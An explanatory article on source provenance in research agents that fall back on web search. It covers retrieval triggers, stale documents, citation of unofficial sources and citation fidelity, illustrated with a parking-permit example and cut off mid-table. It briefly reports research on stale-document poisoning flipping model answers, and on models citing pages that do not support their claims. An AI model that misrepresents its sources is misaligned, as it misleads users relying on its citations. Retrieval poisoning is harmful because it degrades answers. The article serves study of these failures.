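# Source provenance in research agents that fall back on web search: official publishers and the risks of unofficial sources

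## How a research agent combines a curated database with web search

A research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads the results and writes an answer with citations. An institution can run one over a curated database, a collection of documents that the institution has chosen and vetted. Some of these agents also search the live web when the database does not supply an adequate answer. This web fallback lets the agent handle more questions, but it also brings in pages that nobody at the institution has checked. The same answer can then include claims from a vetted document and a stranger's blog, with a link to each. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know each claim's provenance, which includes who published it, in which document and version, and through which intermediaries it reached the agent.

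Suppose a tenants' advice service runs such an agent, and a tenant asks it what a residential parking permit costs. The service's database holds the city's 2024 fee schedule, which lists the permit at $90. The city has since raised the fee, and the current parking page on its website lists $120. A local blogger wrote about permits when they cost $75 and never updated the post. Two other sites, a removals firm's moving guide and a neighbourhood directory, took the $75 figure from the blogger. The right answer is $120, but the agent can find a source to cite for any of the three prices.

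### Why institutions want both

A curated database gives an institution documents that it is willing to stand behind. If the agent draws on nothing else, an error in an answer comes either from the model or from a document that staff can find and correct. But the database contains only what its curators thought to include, as of their last update. Tavily, which sells web search to agent developers, tells them that their internal data is "never complete" because markets shift and competitors launch products. Tavily has a commercial interest in saying this, but databases do go out of date, for example when a city changes its fees.

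A web search nearly always finds something on the question, often something newer than the database holds, but no one has vetted it for the purpose. Public bodies often combine a curated database with web search, as Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, which concerns an Icelandic service on the European Union. For scholarly work, Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, a workshop paper from November 2025, recommend that the agent start with curated collections such as PubMed, the index of medical literature, and only later widen the search to material outside the journals. They worry that an unchecked agent may cite unreviewed blogs, and that researchers cannot audit its conclusions without a log of its sources.

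### From the question to the cited answer

Searching the database usually means retrieval-augmented generation: software looks up relevant passages, and the model writes its answer with those passages in view. The preparation happens before anyone asks anything. Software cuts every document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the tenant's question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose vectors lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *p*:

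cos θ = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Cosine similarity reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The formula doesn't include a document's date or publisher. A line from an expired fee schedule can therefore score as high as a line from the current one, since both are about the price of a permit.

The software then copies the best passages into the model's context, the text that the model can read while it writes. Tavily suggests including three to ten passages, each labeled with the file name, address or document number of its source. Without a label, the context might contain "residential permit, $90" but nothing to show that the fee comes from a 2024 schedule.

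If the passages fall short, the agent can run a web search. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, lists searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page as separate actions. The model can also skip the search. A search alone returns a list of results. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, each result includes the page's title, its address, content from the page, and the date the site was last updated. OpenAI lets developers adjust how much text from the search results reaches the model. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write a short program that filters the results before they enter its context, so the removed material is unavailable when the model writes its answer.

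Reading a whole page takes another step after the search. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a process in which the agent searches, selects the most promising results, retrieves their full text, and then answers with citations. Anthropic says its Claude models open a page when the request points to a specific page or document, but not when the question is open-ended and refers to none. The tenant has named no page, so an agent could well answer from the search results alone.

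The agent also may not get the current text when it opens a page. Anthropic's fetch tool may return a stored copy. A newer version lets developers bypass stored copies but still uses them by default, and OpenAI offers a mode that uses only stored copies. The agent could open the city's parking page and read the version from before the fee went up.

Larger research agents repeat this cycle many times. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes a loop in which the agent plans, searches, reads and searches again before it writes its report. Google estimates that the April 2026 version runs about 80 searches for a typical task. The agent can search an institution's uploaded documents and the public web within one task, so the web is more than a fallback, and vetted material can mix with unvetted material from the start.

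The citations in the model's answer show only part of its research. OpenAI notes that the linked citations cover the most relevant pages, while the complete list of pages consulted, which a developer has to request separately, is often longer. A web citation from Anthropic's tool includes at most 150 characters of the page. Anthropic's *Search results* explains that an institution can also supply its own documents in a format that lets the model cite them the same way it cites web results. This is convenient for developers, but the tenant will see links to the vetted fee schedule and the blog that look alike unless the service labels them.

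Material can also move from the web into the database. Tavily advises developers to store the agent's web findings for future queries, reasoning that they must be relevant to users because the agent needed them. But relevance is a much weaker test than vetting. If the advice service stored findings without reviewing them, the blogger's $75 could be in its curated database by the next morning, and the service would then cite it from there in later answers.

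### One question, three cited answers

This procedure can produce any of the three prices without malfunctioning. In the simplest run, the agent searches the database and finds the line in the 2024 schedule. The line closely matches the question, so the agent stops searching and answers $90, with a link to the city's document.

Suppose instead that the agent treats a 2024 document as too old for a question about a price. It searches the web, opens the city's parking page and answers $120.

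The agent might also search the web and read only the excerpts in the results. The excerpts from the blog post, the moving guide and the directory all give "$75". The excerpt from the city's page covers how to apply, and the agent would have to open the page to see the price further down. So the agent answers $75 and cites the three other sites, which makes this answer look the best supported to a tenant who counts links.

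### What a working link leaves open

Each of these links leads to a real page that shows the stated price. This does not establish who published the page, whether it is in force, whether it supports the claim, or whether the other sources are independent of it.

| Page | Who published it? | In force? | Supports the price in the answer? | Independent of the other pages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 fee schedule | The city | No | Yes, $90 | Independent of the blog; same publisher as the live page |
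| Live parking page | The city | Yes | Yes, $120 | Independent of the blog; same publisher as the schedule |
| Blog post | A private blogger | No | Yes, $75 | Origin of the figure on the two sites below |
| Moving guide and directory | A removals firm and a directory | No | Yes, $75 | No, both copied the blog |

The city is the official publisher here, meaning the body that issues the document or is responsible for the fact. Librarians have long used a similar idea. The chapter *Definitions and why official information is published* recounts that the International Federation of Library Associations defined an official publication in the 1980s as any item that an official body issues to an audience wider than itself. The federation's list of official bodies includes local legislatures, so a city council qualifies.

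The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between issuing an official document and holding a copy of it. Its glossary defines an *Issuing Source* as the authority responsible for generating data or documents, and an *Authoritative Source* as a body that has access to accurate information from that authority, or verified copies of it. NIST wrote both entries for identity checks, but the distinction also applies here, because the city issues the fee schedule and the advice service holds a copy. The service could limit its agent's web searches to official publishers with an allowlist, a list of the only web domains the agent may search, read or cite. This would exclude the blog but would not remove the expired schedule.

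An official page is not always a primary source, meaning the document that first establishes a fact. If the council sets the fee in a schedule and a web editor copies the figure onto the parking page, the page is official but second-hand, and the editor may have mistyped the figure. Textbooks usually illustrate the distinction by contrasting a witness's account of a car accident to the police with the next day's newspaper story. The University at Albany's *Primary Sources*, a library guide that uses this example, warns that the type of document does not settle the matter by itself. A city may use a web page to set a fee or only to repeat one set elsewhere.

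The 2024 schedule fails only on currency, meaning that it is not the version now in force. It is hard to tell from a link whether a document is current. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013), an introduction to a World Wide Web Consortium provenance standard, treats a web page and each of its versions as separate things. In one of its examples, a reader quotes a fact from an article, and the author later changes the fact. A citation that gives only the address leads to the article as it is now, even if the reader quoted an earlier version. The update dates in search results help only a little. Correcting a spelling mistake today may give a blog post about the $75 permit today's date. The date on which a fee takes effect often appears only in the text of the document that sets it.

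Fidelity, meaning whether the cited page supports the claim, is the easiest of these to check because it requires only the answer and the page. Every row of the table passes, so a checker that only compared answers with their cited pages would approve $75, $90 and $120. Fidelity can still fail in small ways. The city's page might list $120 a year where the answer gives $120 a month, or it might limit the price to a household's first car in a line that the 150-character excerpt omits.

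Agreement among sources counts as extra evidence only if their authors got the information separately. Here all three $75 pages trace back to one person's old blog post, but the list of links doesn't show this. Gil and Miles call such a connection derivation, as when one document contains material copied from another. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines provenance, which includes derivation, as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which a reader can use to judge its quality or trustworthiness. Google advises users of its research agent to verify the sources by reviewing the citations. A tenant who did so for the $75 answer would find the same figure on all three pages and probably trust it more, unless one of the copies credited the blogger.

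## How the agent decides to leave its database

In the parking-permit example, the agent tells the tenant $90 if it stops at the database, and $120 or $75 if it also searches the web. The answer therefore depends partly on the trigger, the rule or judgment that sends the agent from the database to the web. Some systems score the database results and search the web when the score is low. Others give the model written instructions about when to search. An agent that finds no good answer in its database can also say so without searching the web.

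### Scoring what the database returned

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) described an early trigger based on scores in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their method, CRAG, puts a small evaluator model between the database and the model that writes the answer. The evaluator is a version of T5-large, a language model with 0.77 billion parameters, that they trained further for the task. It reads the question with one retrieved document at a time, usually ten per question, and scores each document from −1 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant).

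Yan and colleagues took the training examples from PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" They used passages linked to the Wikipedia article on the question's subject as relevant examples, and other passages from the same search as irrelevant ones.

Two thresholds turn the scores into a decision. If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, CRAG calls the retrieval "correct". If every document scores below the lower threshold, it calls the retrieval "incorrect". Anything else is "ambiguous". The decision therefore depends only on the highest score, *s*max:

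- correct if *s*max > upper threshold
- incorrect if *s*max < lower threshold
- ambiguous otherwise

For PopQA the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The table applies them to invented scores, with three documents per question to keep it short.

| Document scores | Highest score | Outcome | What the answering model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82, −0.40, −0.97 | 0.82 | Correct | Database passages |
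| 0.31, −0.62, −0.995 | 0.31 | Ambiguous | Database and web passages |
| −0.992, −0.996, −0.999 | −0.992 | Incorrect | Web passages |

In the first row, one good document is enough to keep the agent in the database, whatever the other two score. CRAG then cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, and keeps the best five that score above −0.5. In the second row, 0.31 is too low for "correct" but far above the lower threshold of −0.99, so the system searches the web and combines the results with what it found in the database. In the third row, it discards all three documents and relies on the web. If the first of them had scored −0.98, the outcome would have been "ambiguous". CRAG stops using the database only when every document scores almost at the bottom of the scale, because the lower threshold is set so close to it.

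Yan and colleagues found these thresholds by experiment. For health claims and school science they chose 0.5 and −0.91, and for biographies 0.95 and −0.91. If the highest score were 0.55, the agent would use only its database for a health question but would add a web search for a PopQA question. An institution that adopts the method has to find thresholds that suit its own documents.

The "ambiguous" outcome was added because early trials with only two outcomes depended too heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. On PopQA, the evaluator was right 84.3% of the time. ChatGPT was right at most 64.7% of the time on the same task, though that comparison dates from early 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

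With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) writing the answers, CRAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5%, using the database alone, to 54.9%. When Yan and colleagues forced every question down the "incorrect" route, so that the model read only web passages, accuracy fell to 47.0%, below the database-only result. On these questions, the web worked better as a supplement to the database than as a replacement for it, so the choice of when to search matters.

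### What the evaluator responds to

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (March 2026), Yalavarthi rebuilt the system with the original evaluator, a newer answering model (Phi-3-mini) and Wikipedia in place of Google. Yalavarthi also examined the evaluator with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each piece of text raised or lowered a score. When the question about Henry Feilden's occupation came with his Wikipedia article, the word "Henry" raised the score by 0.150, but when it came with a document about mitochondria, the same word lowered the score by 0.280. The evaluator also gave a low score to a document that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?", and the first part of the film's name lowered that score by 0.459.

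Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly checks whether the names in the question and the document match, and relies much less on meaning. The analysis covers only nine question-document pairs, so it is suggestive at best. The conclusion fits how Yan and colleagues chose their training examples, since a passage from the article on Henry Feilden will nearly always contain his name.

It also fits two results from the full test. The evaluator labeled 88.3% of a set of school science questions "ambiguous", probably because such questions rarely name a person. In CRAG's original design, each of those labels would have triggered a web search, even if the database had the answer. The evaluator made the opposite mistake on questions about someone's religion. Its most common label for them was "correct", but the system answered only two of the 40 correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages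 were on topic but didn't contain the answer. The high scores therefore kept the agent from searching elsewhere when it needed to.

Searching at the right moment didn't guarantee a better answer either. On the 379 PopQA questions that the evaluator classified as ambiguous, adding a Wikipedia search raised accuracy from 19.3% to 23.0%, but accuracy over all 1,385 questions fell from 54.4% to 53.2%. These figures come from a single run, and a broader search engine might have given better results.

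### Triggers written as rules

Many agents have no separate evaluator, so the model that answers the question also decides where to look. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to set this up. In a fallback chain, the agent tries the next source when it has little confidence in the results from the previous one. In the other, the model reads the question and picks a source, such as the internal documents or the web, before searching.

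Choosing before searching takes little computation but is unreliable. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), models poorly predict which questions they can answer correctly from training alone. One remedy it describes is to ask the model the same question in several wordings or languages and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that it can answer correctly without searching. But a model trained on the blogger's $75 figure could repeat it however the tenant phrased the question.

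The wording of a question is also a poor guide to what a database contains. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They tried to predict from the question alone whether a basic search would be enough or whether a language model should first expand the query, which takes more resources. Four kinds of prediction method failed on real users' questions, because the need for expansion depended on the articles in the index. They instead ran the basic search first and expanded the query only when that search returned no documents, which happened for 27.8% of 1,000 real queries. The expanded query searches the same encyclopedia, so this was not a test of web fallback. But the same reasoning applies to the tenant's question, because its wording doesn't indicate which year's fee schedule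 the advice service holds.

Some systems search their own collection again before leaving it. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes one at a scientific facility that repeats its search when less than half of the retrieved evidence is supported, or when the draft answer contains three or more names that it cannot verify. The system then rewords the query and searches its own documents for up to two more rounds.

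A rule can also limit the number of failed database searches. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that answer questions on Chinese law, gives most of its agents 13 specialized legal tools and one web search tool. After two failed searches of the statute database on any disputed point, the agents must search the web or close the matter with what they have. They may not repeat a search with identical terms, and once they find a good web result, they must go straight to the final answer. Their instructions also list subjects that the local tools cover badly, including new policies, local regulations and foreign law, and direct the agents to the web for those.

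Counting misses requires some judgment from the model. One of the two statute tools looks up an article by its number, which either succeeds or fails. The other returns the statutes whose vectors are closest to the query. This search always returns something, so the model has to decide whether the results count as a hit.

Zhou and colleagues also count it as an error when an agent concludes too early or turns to a general search engine when a specialized legal tool would have served. They selected hard questions, and even the best combination they tested, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one legal or procedural error in 89.0% of its runs. The agents with the shared tools all worked under the same rules, so the results cannot show whether two misses is the right limit.

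### Declining to answer

The agent can also tell the tenant that its documents do not contain the answer. The Icelandic service that Einarsson and colleagues studied did this when its curated articles, unchanged since 2013, lacked the answer. The Danish encyclopedia declines to answer when its searches find nothing. For a public body, this may be safer than answering from an unknown web page, provided that the model detects when it lacks the information.

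Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, tested whether a model recognizes that its database lacks an answer. They turned official Singapore material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules into 331 question-and-answer pairs, and filtered out overlapping pairs so that none would give away the answer to another. They then removed each pair from the database in turn, asked its question, and put it back. Because the needed fact was always missing, the right response was always to decline.

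The model, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, behaved very differently depending on its instructions and the material it received. With a basic prompt and no database material, it declined to answer only 1.8% of the time. Adding the five remaining pairs closest to the question raised the rate to 40.2%. A stricter prompt, which told the model to rely only on the supplied material and to say "I don't know" when that material held no clear answer, raised it to 60.7%. Giving the model the entire remaining database under the same strict prompt lowered the rate to 49.2%.

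Under the strict prompt with five pairs, only 33.1% of the answers it gave instead of declining were even partly correct. Together, the two figures imply that about 26% of all questions received a mostly incorrect answer, compared with about 42% under the basic prompt with the same retrieval. The strict prompt prevented many errors, but answering one in four unanswerable questions incorrectly is still a serious problem.

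These results matter for web fallback even though the model had no web search, because an agent told to search the web when its database lacks an answer must first recognize that the answer is missing. If it did so only as often as GPT-4o did under the strict prompt, it would not search the web for about four in ten of the questions that needed it. Newer models may do better, and an institution can find out by running the same test on its own documents.

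Checking the answers afterwards with a web search also did not reliably catch the errors. Foo and colleagues used a version of Gemini with search to check GPT-4o's answers. When it marked an answer as wrong, it was correct 98.7% of the time, but it marked 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual.

### When the relevant document is out of date

Suppose each of these systems retrieves the city's 2024 fee schedule from its database. The schedule names the residential permit and gives a price, so an evaluator like CRAG's would probably score it well above 0.59, count the retrieval as "correct", and trigger no web search. The encyclopedia's rule would also prevent a web search, because the database returned a document. Even the strict prompt from *Know Or Not* would permit the answer $90, since the schedule states it clearly. The legal agents would record no miss. They might still search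 the web for a question about parking, because their list of web subjects includes local regulations, but only because someone foresaw that the database would be weak on that subject.

The triggers all fail on the expired schedule because they test whether a document is relevant, and the schedule is still relevant. Similarity scores don't account for dates, as the cosine formula showed. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a policy changes from 30 days to 60, and the two versions score almost the same.

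Sometimes the older document even scores higher. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The original security notice closely matches the question and states that no fix exists. The release note announcing the fix mentions a "release" and a version number, and it ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. A system that reads the top five results would miss it and, with the notice at the top, would have no reason to look further. In Bacellar's experiment, GPT-4o-mini with ordinary vector search answered "not patched" for 39% of questions where a patch existed.

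An outdated document can also displace a correct answer that the model would have given without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that outdated documents flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even when the models were not told to trust them.

A trigger can account for a document's validity if the database records it. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe their own commercial system for Chinese official documents, including fee schedules. Before the model writes, software removes documents that are no longer in force or that apply to another place or group of people. If the remaining evidence is insufficient, the system declines to answer and lists what is missing. It scored 97.7 out of 100 on 200 questions, compared with 88.1 for Google's hosted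 file search with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two systems differ in several other ways, so the filter may account for only part of the gap.

Such a filter would catch the 2024 schedule only if the schedule carried an end date or the advice service set a maximum age for prices. The document that replaced the schedule is on the city's website, outside the database, so the filter can't check the old schedule against it.

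### When the search leads to an unvetted page

Suppose the tenant asks whether a permit can be moved to a new car, and the database has nothing on the subject. A relevance trigger correctly sends the agent to the web, but it does not affect whose page the agent uses there.

In CRAG, GPT-3.5 Turbo turns the question into at most three keywords, and the system retrieves five results from Google. Because web pages can be biased or unreliable, Yan and colleagues gave preference to "authoritative and regulated" pages such as Wikipedia, but they did not exclude other sites. Wikipedia is unlikely to cover one city's permit rules. CRAG then selects paragraphs from the pages it opens, using the same evaluator that rejected the database documents. A paragraph by the blogger about moving a permit to a new car could score as well as the city's own.

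The legal agents have a similar problem, although their instructions sound stricter. Their prompt treats a web summary as a valid result if it contains an explicit rule, such as one that begins "In accordance with Article XX of XX Law". This test covers the wording but not the publisher, so a blog post that misquotes a statute in the proper style would pass, and the agent would then have to stop searching and answer.

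## What agents cite when they search the open web

In 2026, three groups of researchers measured whose pages agents cite when they search the web. One asked people to flag bad sources, another counted links to government websites, and the third had a language model grade hundreds of thousands of citations. All three found that agents regularly cite pages that a careful person would avoid. Their estimates of how often differ widely, partly because they asked different kinds of questions.

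### What reviewers thought of the sources

Einarsson and colleagues had people check the Icelandic service's answers before it reopened to the public. The University of Iceland was preparing the service for a national referendum, set for August 29, 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The service's database holds about 670 articles on the EU that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. The team used Gemini 3 Pro to write 287 questions based on the current debate. The service's own Gemini models then answered each question twice, once from the database and once from the web. For the web answers, the instructions listed reputable domains and told the models to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, but this steered them only weakly.

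Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, completed 551 evaluations between early May and early July. The evaluations covered 262 of the database answers and 187 of the web answers. Reviewers judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as accuracy, and separately flagged any source that seemed unfit to cite.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%) and in 16 of the 262 database answers (6%). These figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a database article only for being outdated and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Editors had already approved the database articles, so reviewers weren't asked whether they were trustworthy. The web figure is still worrying by itself. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance, so most of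 the flagged pages were on topic but came from sources the reviewers didn't trust.

Reviewers flagged about 10% of citations, but these affected 35% of answers. Web answers cited 5.8 pages on average, which gave a typical answer several chances to include a bad citation.

The reviewers explained 77 of their web flags in writing. Their most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet (17 comments) or was an opinion piece (16). In another 15 comments, they asked for a primary source instead of a second-hand one. One reviewer objected to a news item that only loosely translated someone else's article, and another to a news story based on a Facebook post. The two sites that copied the blogger's $75 figure are also second-hand sources. Less common complaints concerned personal blogs, pages without references, broken links and Wikipedia, which one reviewer objected to because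 anyone can write on it.

Some comments show that the same page can be a good source for one claim and a bad one for another. One reviewer flagged a page when the answer cited it for a fact, but accepted it in a passage about what people were saying in the debate. Another couldn't decide about an experienced specialist's personal blog, which gave plenty of data but no references. The publisher's name wasn't enough to judge a page by, either. Vísir, a mainstream news portal, received eight flags, and every one for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public.

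Each flag is one person's judgment. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of those. The reviewers could also see whether an answer came from the database or the web. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers, as specialists in EU affairs, might have pro-EU leanings. This matters because the most flagged outlet, Útvarp Saga, openly opposes EU membership.

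Flags also can't reveal a good source that the model overlooked. RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, appeared in none of the 287 web answers. The same model cited it 50 times in a separate run with nearly the same instructions but a different output format. An institution that checks its agent's sources should therefore check them again after even a small technical change.

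### Why good writing doesn't help

In the Icelandic review, a reader could hardly have spotted a bad source from the quality of the answer. Among web answers with a flagged source, 73% read well in Icelandic, compared with 83% of the others. The two groups were also close on whether they answered the question (90% and 93%), kept to its scope (90% and 95%) and avoided made-up content (84% and 92%). None of these differences was statistically significant, but all four favored the answers without flags, so a larger study might find a weak connection between flagged sources and worse answers.

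In their overall verdicts, however, the reviewers considered 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of the others. Einarsson and colleagues take this as a sign that an editor's general judgment catches part of the problem. But the reviewers flagged sources and gave their verdicts in the same sitting, so they may have marked an answer down because they had just seen its sources, which a tenant who reads only the answer would not see.

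### More answers and more errors

The web had much better coverage than the database. The model answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations when it used web search, compared with 48.5% when it used the database. In 87% of the database failures, the model declined to answer, saying that the service's material did not contain enough information.

When the model did answer, the two paths were about equally accurate. Reviewers judged 89% of the answered database evaluations and 85% of the answered web evaluations factually accurate, which is not a significant difference. Combining these rates gives a rough picture of what a public service would get from 100 questions:

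- **Database:** 0.485 × 0.89 gives about 43 accurate answers. Another 5 answers are inaccurate, and about 52 questions go unanswered.
- **Web:** 0.915 × 0.85 gives about 78 accurate answers. Another 14 are inaccurate, and 8 or 9 questions go unanswered.

This is only an illustration, because the two paths answered different sets of questions, and those the database covered may have been easier. The web path's extra errors also come largely from answering nearly twice as many questions. Even with the database's 89% accuracy, it would have produced about 10 inaccurate answers.

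On these figures, switching from the database to the web adds about four accurate answers for every inaccurate one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error can do. A tenant given the wrong price for a parking permit loses a little time or money, but one given the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction could lose their home. The second tenant would have been better off if the agent had given them a phone number instead of an answer.

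Web fallback might keep most of the benefit of web search with less reliance on unvetted sources, although the study didn't test it. Reviewers assessed both answers to 179 of the questions. The web path answered 82 that the database path did not, and the reverse happened 8 times. An agent that searched the web only after its database failed could have gained those 82 answers and still cited vetted articles wherever they were enough.

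An agent that falls back on web search would need a better trigger than a disclaimer in the model's answer about lacking information. That disclaimer appeared in 70% of all database answers, including many that the reviewers accepted as answering the question, so searching the web every time it appeared would often be unnecessary.

### How often the links lead to a government website

Many of the Icelandic questions concerned a political argument, where it is sometimes reasonable to cite an opinion piece. But a public body usually decides the answers to questions about fees, benefits and permits. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 questions of this kind.

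Experts chose 576 pages from public-sector websites in Canada, the United States and Australia, divided evenly among federal, state or provincial, and local government. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote multiple-choice questions from each page, and two researchers checked every question. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which have newer successors. Every model searched with Exa and could retrieve up to ten pages per question.

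To measure how often the models cited official sources, Liu and colleagues drew up a rule about which government websites count:

| Level of the question | Websites that count |
|---|---|
| Federal | Federal government |
| State or provincial | That state or province, and the federal government |
| Local | That city or municipality, its state or province, and the federal government |

For a question about San Francisco, for example, pages from the city, California and the US government are allowed. For a question about a federal benefit, only federal pages are allowed, even if California's website explains the benefit correctly.

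The authoritative hit rate is the average share of a model's citations that satisfy this rule:

*H* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*aᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of questions for which the model cited at least one page, *nᵢ* is the number of different pages it cited for question *i*, and *aᵢ* is the number of those pages on a website that counts. If the tenant's answer cites the city's parking page, the blog, the moving guide and the directory, its share is 1/4, or 0.25. If a second answer cites only the city's page, its share is 1, and the average over the two answers is 0.625.

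The ten models scored between 0.63 and 0.71, so roughly three or four in ten links in a typical answer did not lead to an appropriate government website, even though every question came from a public-sector page. Three OpenAI models had the highest rates, but the differences were small.

The hit rate depends only on who owns the website. An answer counts as a hit even if it cites the city's expired fee schedule or a federal transport page that doesn't mention parking permits. This may be why the rate is a poor predictor of whether a model answers correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but was in the lower group on hit rate, while GPT-5.4-mini was in the top group and ranked seventh in accuracy.

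### Local questions and missing pages

Accuracy fell as the level of government became more local. The ten models averaged 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones, and 56.7% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that local sources are scarce in the models' training data. The lower accuracy on local questions is a problem for a tenants' advice service, since many of its questions concern a single city.

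The models also searched more often on local questions. GPT-5.4 searched for 93.3% of them, compared with 40.4% of federal questions, and its accuracy was slightly higher at the local level. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for nearly every question at every level, but its accuracy was still 22.5 percentage points lower on local questions than on federal ones.

A question can have several correct options, and a model that picks only some of them gets no credit. For example, one question asks how to obtain a national police check in Australia, and two of its eight options are correct: applying through an accredited body and applying through a police agency. On a sample of 150 questions scored under the same rule, five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.3%.

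To find out where the models went wrong, Liu and colleagues repeated every question that had been answered incorrectly, with search turned off and the official page the question came from supplied to the model. If the model still got it wrong, they classified the error as a failure of comprehension. If the model got it right, they checked the log of the original attempt to see whether the model had searched and whether it had found that page.

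| What happened in the original attempt | Answer when given the official page | Share of errors, averaged over models |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not search | Correct | 34.5% |
| It searched but did not retrieve the official page | Correct | 37.6% |
| It retrieved the official page but answered incorrectly | Correct | About a quarter |
| Any of these | Still incorrect | A few percent |

In the first two rows, which cover 72.1% of the errors, the model answered without the official page in its context. This share varied with how often a model searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5% of all questions, and 92.9% of its errors fell into these two rows. For DeepSeek V3.2, which nearly always searched, the share was 48.9%.

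An institution could prevent some errors of the first kind by requiring a search. In other cases the search would miss the right page, and the error would move to the second row. The count in that row may be somewhat too high, because a page counts as missing unless the model retrieved the exact address the question came from, even if the model found the same fact on another official page.

The bottom row is small, but it shows that an official source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. One question was about when a child at secondary school still qualifies for Australia's Child Care Subsidy. According to the official page, the child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 restated these conditions correctly, then chose an option that covered any child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision. This answer would have passed both a check for official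 links and a check that the explanation matched the page.

### Whether the source suits the subject

Government websites are a sensible standard for questions about public services, but many questions have no official answer. A programmer with a broken script usually gets better help from other programmers than from any public body. The standard for such questions is source suitability, which means whether a type of source is credible enough for the kind of question asked.

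Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured suitability on a large scale in *Verified Misguidance*. In May they released CITETRACE, a dataset built from 11,200 questions posted on 28 of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and cooking. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they put each question to ten models with web search, without telling the models which sources to prefer. They then downloaded as many of the cited pages as they could, which left 761,495 citations to grade.

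GPT-4o-mini did the grading. For each citation, it identified the subject of the cited page and the type of source, and the team looked up the combination in a matrix of scores from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 count as unsuitable. The full matrix has ten subjects, of which these five show the range:

| Subject of the page | Official institution | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
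|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A forum gets the top score for programming, where other users test the answers, and the bottom score for medicine. Seo and colleagues had 100 specialists, ten per subject, independently rate the same combinations of source type and subject, and their average ratings were close to the scores in the matrix.

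By this standard, 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. The share was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law or finance, where bad information can do the most damage, and 21.1% for other subjects. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, companies 21.1% and official institutions 17.5%. Official institutions had a much larger share in the civic test, at 63% to 71%, but Stack Exchange users often ask about things that no government publishes, such as how two image-recognition models differ.

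For the tenant's question, the matrix gives the blogger's post about parking permits a 1 if the grader classifies it as law, but a 4, which counts as suitable, if the grader classifies it as everyday life. The city's page passes either way, but so would a page from another city with a different price, because the score doesn't depend on which institution is responsible for the fact. The matrix's "official institution" column also includes universities, professional associations and accredited nonprofits, so it is broader than what a tenants' service would mean by official publishers.

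### Suitable sources and faithful citations

Seo and colleagues also measured fidelity by comparing the text attached to each citation with the cited page. The page fully supported the text in 61.2% of citations. In another 7.1%, the model overstated what the page said, for example by dropping a "may". The team counted 30.6% as unfaithful, made up of 24.5% where the main claim was missing from the page and 6.1% where the page had only loosely related material. Their definition of a failure oddly excludes the remaining 1.1%, which contradicted the page.

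The models with the most suitable sources were often the least faithful to them:

| Model | Unsuitable sources | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% |
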